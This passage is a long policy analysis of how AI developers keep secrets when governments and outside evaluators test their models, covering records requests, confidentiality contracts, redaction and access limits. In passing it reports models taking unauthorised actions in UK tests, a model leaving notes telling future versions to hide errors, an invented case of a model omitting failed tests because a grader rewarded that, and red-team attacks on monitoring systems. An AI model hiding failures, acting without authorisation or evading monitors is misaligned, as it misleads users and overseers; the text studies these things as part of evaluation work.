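An early release of documents contained 132 pages, but the government had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they showed little beyond the involvement of two officials, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and the US chief technology officer Ethan Klein. The two sides then agreed in September on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that as well, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses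 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and released none of them. Bot Mutiny described the index:

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to developers naming approved trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

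Exemption 1 covers classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice, among other things.

The result is encouraging for a developer worried about its secrets. The government withheld everything, including seven pages of its own procedures, and used Exemption 4 to protect customer lists. It therefore seems unlikely to give a journalist Google's training methods.

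But the case is weak evidence of how strong Exemption 4 is. The government didn't claim it for the framework, and claimed two other exemptions alongside it for the customer lists. Nobody asked for a developer's technical information, so the agencies never had to decide whether to protect it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims, and a judge may still order the release of some records.

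Some of the claims also look weak. In early August, a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but that the government wasn't going to "broadcast" it. By the end of October, the government was claiming Exemption 1 for it, saying disclosure could gravely damage national security. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. The 2015 act that the government cites under Exemption 3 expires unless Congress renews it, and according to Protect Democracy, it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

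The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation had also asked for the framework, arguing that the agencies behind it don't have executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret.

Even a complete refusal reveals some information. The index dates the messages naming trusted partners from 25 June to 17 September 2026, so a rival can tell that the government was clearing partners for early access in that period. This could have helped a rival very little by the time the index came out, six weeks after the last message. An index written during a review would be more useful to a rival.

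Records can also come out through Congress. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, whose members can ask for test reports directly. In August, members began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings, according to N+. Whatever an agency tells a committee stays confidential only if the members and their staff keep it quiet.

### Agencies that use or regulate AI

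Developers can have reason to worry even if a government tester leaks nothing outside the government, because other parts of the government use the same information. This is partly by design, since the framework spreads the review among several agencies and the executive order directs the Homeland Security secretary to help other agencies, states and local authorities get access to covered models where appropriate.

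Each agency that sees the information adds people who could leak it. If each person with access has an independent one in 200 chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 6 per cent with 12 people and about 39 per cent with 100. The one in 200 figure is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with the number of people whatever the figure is.

Intelligence agencies may also want what the tests reveal. Hickok objected that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of assessing AI models and lets the government help decide who gets them early. A Semafor column described the same arrangement as an advantage, arguing that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new models, which could help it attack and defend computer networks. The government would want to keep this use private.

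That defence of secrecy should worry a developer. If the government's purpose is a head start, the testers have a reason to look for uses as well as dangers. A developer might submit a model so that testers can check whether it helps hackers, and later find that a military agency has learned from those tests which attacks the model does best. The developer wouldn't necessarily lose anything to a rival, but it would lose control over how people use its model.

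Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much control over a model's use can matter. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". Two months afterwards, CAISI announced that Anthropic's testing agreement had new terms. Developers often give CAISI models with few or no safeguards, so Anthropic has to trust CAISI not to pass on the access that the Pentagon has been demanding. There is no public sign that CAISI has passed it on.

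A more ordinary worry is that the government also buys AI models. An agency that has seen test results for several unreleased models could use them to negotiate prices, or wait for a better model before signing a contract. Its officials might also tell one bidder roughly what another can offer. Federal law forbids officials from disclosing one bidder's confidential bid to another before they award a contract, but a test result from a different agency may not count as part of a bid.

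The Commerce Department has a further conflict because it tests AI models through CAISI and controls exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. On 12 June 2026, the bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, according to Protect Democracy. The bureau used an export-control power that no one had applied to an AI model before, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Whatever prompted the directive, developers now have to consider that anything they show one part of the department could influence a decision by another.

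The Trade Secrets Act offers little help here, because it punishes only disclosure that the law doesn't authorise, and agencies often have legal authority to share information with each other for official purposes. A developer needs an explicit promise about how the government will use its information, as *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, which the agency could draw on when it considered competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets are property, and that the government might have to pay for using or disclosing them if it had explicitly promised not to. Without such a promise, the company had no claim of that kind.

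The executive order mentions limits on use only as one of several items that the framework was supposed to fill in. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer's protection depends on the wording of the framework and of its own agreement, neither of which is public.

CAISI may also be moving closer to the White House. According to N+, two former government officials told the Associated Press that White House officials recently asked CAISI to report informally to an office there. Some critics fear that political staff will change or suppress the findings. Others think that being nearer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. For a developer, the move would bring test results closer to people who also talk to its competitors' executives.

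### Other governments

US and UK government institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 before its release. They gave it tasks in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get past its safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90 per cent of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones.

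The institutes compared Anthropic's upgraded model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those models were already public, so OpenAI's rivals could learn little from the comparison that they couldn't measure themselves. The institutes published their report only after Anthropic had released the upgraded model. The risk would have been greater if they had compared two companies' unreleased models, because each company could have learned from one sentence in a draft how its model compared with the other's.

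UK AISI still tests models by voluntary agreement, and there is better documentation of which models it receives than of the confidentiality it promises in return. In the summer of 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with important safety filters switched off and with internet access. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the institute announced these results together, anyone could compare the two rivals' models on a kind of failure that neither company would have chosen to publicise.

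British law protects companies from public records requests roughly as well as US law does. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that someone gave the government in confidence, if they could sue for breach of confidence over its release. It also protects trade secrets and commercial interests, unless the public interest favors release. A separate exemption covers confidential information obtained from another state, which would help if CAISI shared results with the British government.

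Neither country's public-records law stops the two governments from sharing results in private. An American developer that agrees to a joint test has presumably accepted this. The White House framework is less clear. Axios reported that it was uncertain whether foreign governments could become trusted partners, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that US allies outside the process would be left guessing how the reviews would work. A developer may not object to the British seeing its model but would want to know before someone else decides to give them access.

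The European Union differs because it can compel a developer to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand technical documentation, which must cover a model's architecture, number of parameters and training process. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access through an API or other means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

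Under these rules, the Commission could require Anthropic to disclose the architecture that it keeps even from METR. The Commission is less of a threat to release plans because its powers mainly concern models already on sale in the EU.

Under Article 78 of the act, these powers come with a duty of confidentiality for the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act, including outside experts. They must protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for what they strictly need, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also require its officials to keep business secrets after they leave their jobs, while the US Trade Secrets Act doesn't clearly apply to former officials.

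Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, including developers' secrets, with regulators in countries outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. American companies may also suspect that European officials want European developers such as Mistral to catch up. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge how well Article 78 works.

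A foreign state could steal a model by hacking the government agencies that test it. The agencies involved in the US framework have lost secrets before. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. In 2020, Russian hackers got into systems at the Treasury, which helped design the framework, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Hackers have got into OpenAI too, so these attacks don't show that a government would protect a model worse than its developer would. But giving the government a copy creates a second place from which spies could steal the model.

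### The complaint from smaller developers

Smaller companies have the opposite complaint, that the government keeps too much secret. On 9 September, 28 advocacy groups, ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could distort the market and entrench those companies' models.

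Companies that know the rules can plan for them. If Anthropic knows what security the government expects and when a review begins, it can fit a 30-day wait into its schedule. A smaller developer that expects to reach the threshold next year has to guess at both. The three companies that commented on the draft also had a chance to shape the rules before their competitors knew what was in them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this objection.

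The framework leaves out open-model developers, so they face fewer obligations, which could help them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reported that some feared customers would turn to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others weren't sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

Reports differ on how many companies have seen the rules. Nolan's source said that only a handful were in the room on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. The complaint is therefore stronger for companies that weren't invited than for small companies in general.

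The trusted partners may gain more than people who have only read the rules. A security firm that receives a powerful new model weeks before its competitors can find weaknesses in its customers' software sooner and advertise the fact. Protect Democracy complained that the competitors don't know what the partners know, or why the government left them out. Early access also creates another group of people who might leak what the model can do.

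Developers and their smaller rivals could both get most of what they want, because the programme's rules and the developers' secrets are mostly in different documents. Publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners, for instance, would not reveal any developer's customers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. The coalition's letter also accepted that some passages might have to stay secret.

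The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that national security tests may involve classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. That is a good reason to hide the benchmark but not the confidentiality terms. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies worried that developers who hadn't been briefed might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. Such a developer would have to decide whether to give the government its best model without having read the promises meant to protect it.

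## What do contracts let developers withhold?

A developer that hires or hosts a private evaluator agrees on a contract with it before sharing anything secret. In October 2026, Reuters described a term in one such contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing the developer's confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies usually ask the same of any firm they work with. But unlike an accountant or a cleaning company, an evaluator usually needs to publish what it learns, and most of its evidence comes from the developer.

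### How a confidentiality agreement works

In a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement, someone who receives information promises to keep it secret and to use it only for an agreed purpose. METR's agreement with Anthropic is mutual, so Anthropic has to protect METR's secrets too. A developer that obtained an evaluator's unpublished test questions, for example, could train a model on them, and the model would then score well without being any safer.

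The agreement has to define what counts as confidential. The definition may cover only documents that the developer has marked, or it may cover anything a sensible person would recognise as secret, which can include remarks in a meeting and the evaluator's own test results. Agreements normally exclude information that is already public, that the recipient already knew, or that the recipient worked out without using the secret material. An evaluator that finds a weakness in a model anyone can buy can therefore normally publish it, even if the developer would rather it didn't.

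The agreement also limits who may see the information, usually to people who need it for the job. When Anthropic shared its draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, only a small team at METR received it. The team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document.

Many confidentiality agreements last for a fixed period, often two to five years, but protect trade secrets for as long as they stay secret. An evaluator may learn a release date, which is worthless to a rival after the release, or a training method, which could still be valuable when a five-year agreement ends. Some American courts have treated an expired agreement as a sign that the owner didn't take reasonable steps to protect a secret.

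Some technology contracts include a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever confidential information they remember. A developer worried about tacit knowledge would refuse such a clause.

Contracts also determine who approves publication and whether confidential information can be published if the developer does nothing. Under a consent rule, like the one Reuters described, confidential information stays out of the report unless the developer agrees to include it, whereas under a redaction rule the evaluator can include it unless the developer asks for that specific information to be removed. METR's report on four developers' internal models in the spring of 2026 used consent. METR gave each company a private report, the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Consent makes it easier for a company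 to withhold something quietly, because readers see no gap where the information would have been.

A developer can sue an evaluator that breaks its promise of confidentiality, but US law limits this. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect someone who publishes the secret or gives it to a journalist. Much of what worries evaluators, such as a model that hides its mistakes, may not be illegal, so reporting it may not be protected.

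### The negotiations of October 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A person familiar with the matter later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in negotiations.

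Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

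Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI's denial does not rule out control over parts of a report. The story's sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the talks, but the companies' replies support much of what the sources said.

The companies' stated fear was that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. Letting developers approve reports doesn't prevent that, because an evaluator can keep a secret out of a report and still tell a new employer about it. Approval can stop a report from revealing a secret to every competitor, but redacting the secret would normally be enough. A right to reject the whole report also gives the developer power over conclusions that contain no secrets.

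Developers can reasonably argue for more than a fixed list of redactions. Facts that are harmless on their own, such as a training date, a cost and a sudden jump in one skill, can together reveal a secret. A company may also invent a technique after the list is written. But a developer could deal with both problems by reading a draft and objecting to specific passages, without being able to block the rest.

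A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. Someone familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. No outside rule settles these arguments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, included independent evaluation but didn't specify how to conduct it.

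### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. Anthropic announced its own system the next day. As Reuters describes it, evaluators gain more freedom to publish as they rise:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this one.
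- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
- In the top tier, METR has similar publication rights along with employee-level access.

The lowest tier seems to conflict with Anthropic's own standards. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company lists four things an outside evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish its observations without prior restrictions. An evaluator that needs approval to publish doesn't have that freedom. Anthropic's argument about building trust is a reason a new evaluator might start in this tier, but it doesn't address how long the evaluator should stay there.

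At the top tier, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow, predefined categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. Anthropic also keeps METR from seeing information in these areas, so redaction there mostly covers what an employee accidentally reveals or METR works out from other records.

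It is less clear whether the agreement lets Anthropic withhold training methods. They aren't among CNA's examples, but Anthropic classes training information as commercially sensitive. Training methods may belong to a category that CNA didn't mention. If they don't, Anthropic would have to persuade METR to leave them out. This may be the most important detail in the agreement for METR, because a model's bad behaviour often results from its training.

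METR can also describe Anthropic's redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. This makes excessive redaction risky for Anthropic, since readers might take METR's complaint more seriously than the missing passage. The right is useful only to the extent that METR feels free to use it. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer that chooses its evaluators can choose someone else next time, which is one reason evaluators asked in a public letter for protection from retaliation.

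### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI used to have more control over what its evaluators published. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Three months later, OpenAI called such tests independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods. METR did choose how to measure GPT-5, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish the result.

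In a summer 2026 exercise, METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring systems. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. This appears to conflict with the normal practice OpenAI described to Reuters, though the exercise began in July, before OpenAI gave that description. Some secrecy made sense because a full description of how to evade the monitors would help attackers, but telling readers that a redaction existed would not have helped them much. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

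OpenAI signed its current agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, each for different work. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish some of what it learns. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has tentatively agreed to assess the company's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

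These limits on scope can keep information out of a report without any redaction to alert readers. METR sets its own priorities within the run it is studying, but its report would probably not include a problem that arose only in another run.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, show most clearly what OpenAI can withhold. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Each will explain its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions Apollo couldn't answer.

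OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically impractical, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News. It can then ask for redactions of confidential information in Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to do either simply because the information makes it look bad. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

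A separate rule bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI officially confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for turning informal information into official statements.

A good argument for attestation is that an engineer may misremember an experiment or present a private theory as fact, and it would be unfair to publish that as the company's position. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. OpenAI approves which employees Apollo may talk to, so it could often guess who had spoken. After the October dismissals, an employee might decide that a candid answer wasn't worth the risk.

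The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Who controls publication | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Anthropic | Anything, since it approves the report | Not stated |
| Anthropic, middle tier | The evaluator | Passages it redacts | Can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, top tier | METR | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Can judge redactions publicly without revealing their contents |
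| OpenAI, monitoring exercise, summer 2026 | Both, by agreeing to publish only a summary | Detail beyond the summary, and sensitive passages within it | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo pilot | Apollo | Confidential information, and employees' statements that lack attestation or independent proof | Can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations |

On paper, METR's agreement with Anthropic gives an evaluator the strongest position, because Anthropic can redact only material that fits an agreed category. Apollo's terms let OpenAI redact anything confidential, which could cover most of what Apollo sees, but they don't let it redact material just to protect its image.

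### How METR checks redactions

An evaluator who has read the unredacted report can tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or embarrassing information, which readers of the public version can't. METR began checking Anthropic's redactions this way in October 2025, when it reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts and answered questions in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025).

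METR used the same four tests in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version.

| Test | What METR asked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Four passages labelled as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter |
| Justification | Did the stated reasons fit? | Mostly. One of the four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security |
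| Balance | Did Anthropic's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the hidden passages matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Unlike a black bar, this tells readers roughly what is missing and that someone outside the company thought its absence did little harm. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, particularly about balance, where METR has to estimate how much a passage would be worth to Anthropic's rivals. METR may know more about this than most outsiders because it has tested those rivals' models. But if it knew that a competitor already used the same method, it couldn't say so without breaking its promise of confidentiality to that competitor.

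The check also covers only what Anthropic removed from the report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR didn't assess whether the company should have made those answers public. In one case, METR had criticised the evidence on whether training encouraged the model to seek power, then downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic privately shared more results. Readers learned that Anthropic's automated check had failed on 4 per cent of its training environments and that staff had reviewed those by hand, but they couldn't see all of the evidence that changed METR's mind.

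Private exchanges can also improve the public record. METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its own report by 3 March. METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. It also published the earlier review, so readers can see its original objections.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, which led METR to reword one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In the published version, METR still argues that the changes might be large enough to make good behaviour by Opus 4.5 weak evidence about Opus 4.6, but it gives less of the reason. METR said that nothing it removed was essential to its major conclusions.

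At the time, Anthropic could also veto the whole review. Vetoes are hard for outsiders to study because a successful one might leave no trace. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have asked why if no review had appeared.

Anthropic still had the veto when METR examined a different section of Anthropic's February risk report, on whether AI could automate research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. Anthropic let METR publish this without redactions, which is reasonable evidence that the company didn't use its veto to suppress criticism, at least when the criticism didn't dispute its main conclusion.

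The May review also shows how an outsider with private evidence can catch a mistake that the public can't. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five gave answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR published this and expected Anthropic to correct its report.

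That section had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal monitoring of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. The number of redactions in a report therefore doesn't show how much the developer withheld.

In both reviews, METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions and end their general veto. Anthropic agreed to this for METR in October. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also said it will ask all its internal and external reviewers whether its redactions are appropriate.

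### One finding under three sets of terms

Suppose an evaluator discovers something that a developer would rather not publish, and wants to write:

*In about one task in ten, the model leaves failed tests out of its reports to users. This began when the company started using a second model to grade those reports. The grader gave lower marks to reports that mentioned a failure.*

This finding is invented, but the behaviour is realistic. According to UA.News, OpenAI has published evidence that during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users. The first sentence of the invented finding describes a risk that users should know about. The other two explain its cause and reveal part of a training method.

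An evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier would probably have seen only the behaviour, but suppose an employee had mentioned the grader. Anthropic would have to approve the report before anyone could read it. It might approve all three sentences, or only the first, and then the public would learn that the model hides failures but not why. It could also reject the whole report, and the contract would determine whether the evaluator could disclose that.

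In the top tier, METR could publish the first sentence even if Anthropic objected, since it contains no customer data, legal advice or architecture. METR could publish the other two sentences only if training methods fall outside the agreed categories of information Anthropic can withhold, which is uncertain. Otherwise, the public would see only the first sentence and METR's comment on the removal. METR might write that Anthropic had removed an explanation of the cause, that the explanation mattered to METR's conclusion, and that METR disagreed with the decision. Even this comment could be hard to word without hinting too strongly at what was removed.

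Under Apollo's terms, what Apollo can publish depends on how it learned the information. If an OpenAI engineer mentioned the grader in casual conversation, Apollo couldn't publish the explanation on that basis alone. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, the public would read that the model hides failures and that OpenAI had refused to confirm a statement relevant to the cause. Apollo could add that it was therefore less sure whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

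Apollo could also try to prove the point from records, since its access includes training runs and the rewards the model received. Imagine it found 1,000 attempts in which a test had failed. The 400 reports that left out the failure earned an average reward of 0.8, and the 600 that admitted it earned 0.5. Apollo would no longer need the engineer's word. It would still have to check that the dishonest reports hadn't scored better for some other reason, such as clearer writing. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the figures and the description of the grader as confidential evidence. But it couldn't ask Apollo to remove the conclusion merely for being unfavourable. The public might then read:

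*Training rewarded the model for hiding failures. OpenAI redacted the evidence for this, so readers can't check it.*

Other developers could use the full version to check whether their own graders penalise honest reports. The first developer might object that it had paid to discover the problem, and the objection could have legal force because American law can treat knowledge of what doesn't work as a trade secret. Careful redaction could largely satisfy both sides. The evaluator could publish that an automated grader had penalised honest reports, while the developer withheld which model it used, how it set the marks and how it fixed the problem.

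## Which staffing rules and access limits are meant to stop leaks?

A developer can sue over a broken confidentiality agreement only if it discovers the leak, so developers also try to prevent leaks. Some measures restrict whom evaluators can work for or put someone in the room to watch them. Others restrict what evaluators can see and take away.

### Rules about people

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two staffing rules under discussion in October 2026. One would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The other would have the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. Reuters' only source for these rules was one unnamed person, and no developer is publicly known to have adopted either.

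The effect of a ban on working for two developers depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. If it covers individuals, METR could keep its six people at Anthropic and send others to OpenAI, as long as the two groups didn't discuss their work. If it covers organisations, METR would have to choose between its place in Anthropic's offices and its November agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI has signed agreements with all three. If none of the three could work for another developer, Anthropic, Google and Meta would have to find other evaluators.

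A ban on simultaneous work would also leave testers free to work with competing developers one after another, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and OpenAI's in the summer.

A waiting period would cover that gap. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing jobs, in both directions, mainly to protect auditors' independence. An auditor who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. But a wait also protects secrets that expire. Six months would be longer than almost any release date or test result stays secret, and longer than OpenAI's lead of about four months in reasoning models. It would do less to protect a training method that rivals still hadn't found when the wait ended.

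No AI evaluator is publicly known to have a waiting period for departing staff. California law makes one hard to impose because it voids nearly all contracts that stop a worker from joining a competitor, and METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all based there. English courts will enforce a reasonable restriction, and press reports in 2025 said that Google DeepMind had paid some departing staff in Britain to stay away from competitors for up to a year. An American evaluator could offer similar pay to researchers who agreed to wait. METR could probably afford this for a few people, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but smaller evaluators might not be able to.

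Rules about shares are more common. Apollo Research takes people off an evaluation if it thinks they have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. This protects their judgement but, like the federal ethics rules for CAISI's staff, still lets someone with shares in one developer test its rivals' models. A ban on shares in any AI developer would fix this. It would mainly affect former employees of these companies, who may own a lot of stock and are often the best qualified to evaluate their old competitors.

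In an open letter that Tom's Guide described, a group of evaluators proposed a similar rule for organisations: embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Rules like this can make evaluators more independent without always making them more discreet. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has run a joint business group with the company since December 2025. That is a good reason to doubt Accenture's independence, but it is probably also a reason to expect Accenture to keep Anthropic's secrets, because it could lose a valuable partner over a leak.

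The most intrusive of these measures is to have the developer's staff watch evaluators. A watcher could notice an evaluator photographing a screen or opening files outside the agreed scope. But the watcher would also learn how the evaluator works, including which records they look at first, and would hear what employees tell the evaluator. METR proposes that evaluators should be able to interview staff in private, which constant observation would prevent.

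METR says it also checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, then trains each of them individually to avoid careless remarks, with a colleague playing someone who asks awkward questions. This should reduce accidental leaks, but it wouldn't stop someone who wanted to leak.

### Limits on what evaluators can see and take away

The six METR employees at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware, which keeps its files on machines it controls. On such machines, a developer can record which files an evaluator opens, block copying to other devices, and close the account when the job ends. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to close them.

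When evaluators work from their own offices, the developer depends on their security instead. METR allows only approved programs on its computers and requires physical security keys or similar devices for logging in. It sends most activity logs to a central system that checks for signs of stolen accounts and unusual access, and it escalates any alarm not resolved within 12 hours. Logs are useful for catching someone who downloads thousands of transcripts, but they don't capture conversations, which is why OpenAI's investigators asked to see its researchers' personal phones.

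For the most sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read them, on the developer's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use on-site reading rooms and escorts. In the strictest rooms, visitors hand over their phones and take no notes out. These rules would protect a set of a thousand chains of thought well, because nobody could memorise it, but they would do little to protect the kind of algorithmic secret that Helen Toner described, which may be one sentence long.

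Evaluators can also limit how many of their own people know a secret. Apollo Research aims to keep sensitive information to as few people as practical. If each person with access had a one in 200 chance of leaking in a year, the figure used as an example for government agencies, cutting a team from 12 people to three would lower the chance of at least one leak that year from about 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

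Under structured access, the developer builds an interface that runs the evaluator's analysis and returns only chosen outputs. An evaluator might test whether the model's internal activity on 500 prompts resembles its activity when it lies. The interface could return one score per prompt and keep the activations on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for documents, with an AI system summarising material too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator would have to trust the summary, which is awkward if the developer's own model wrote it.

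The outputs a developer chooses to show evaluators can still reveal more than it intended. Carlini and colleagues got around an interface that showed only five probabilities at a time by sending many requests, so an interface for evaluators needs to limit both the number of requests and what each one returns.

The simplest limit is to withhold the information altogether, as Anthropic does with model architecture. Unlike the other access limits, this also prevents leaks of tacit knowledge, because evaluators never see the information. But an architecture can affect safety, as the dispute over Astra's design showed. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture might notice that a model's reasoning had become harder to follow but not learn why.

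### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

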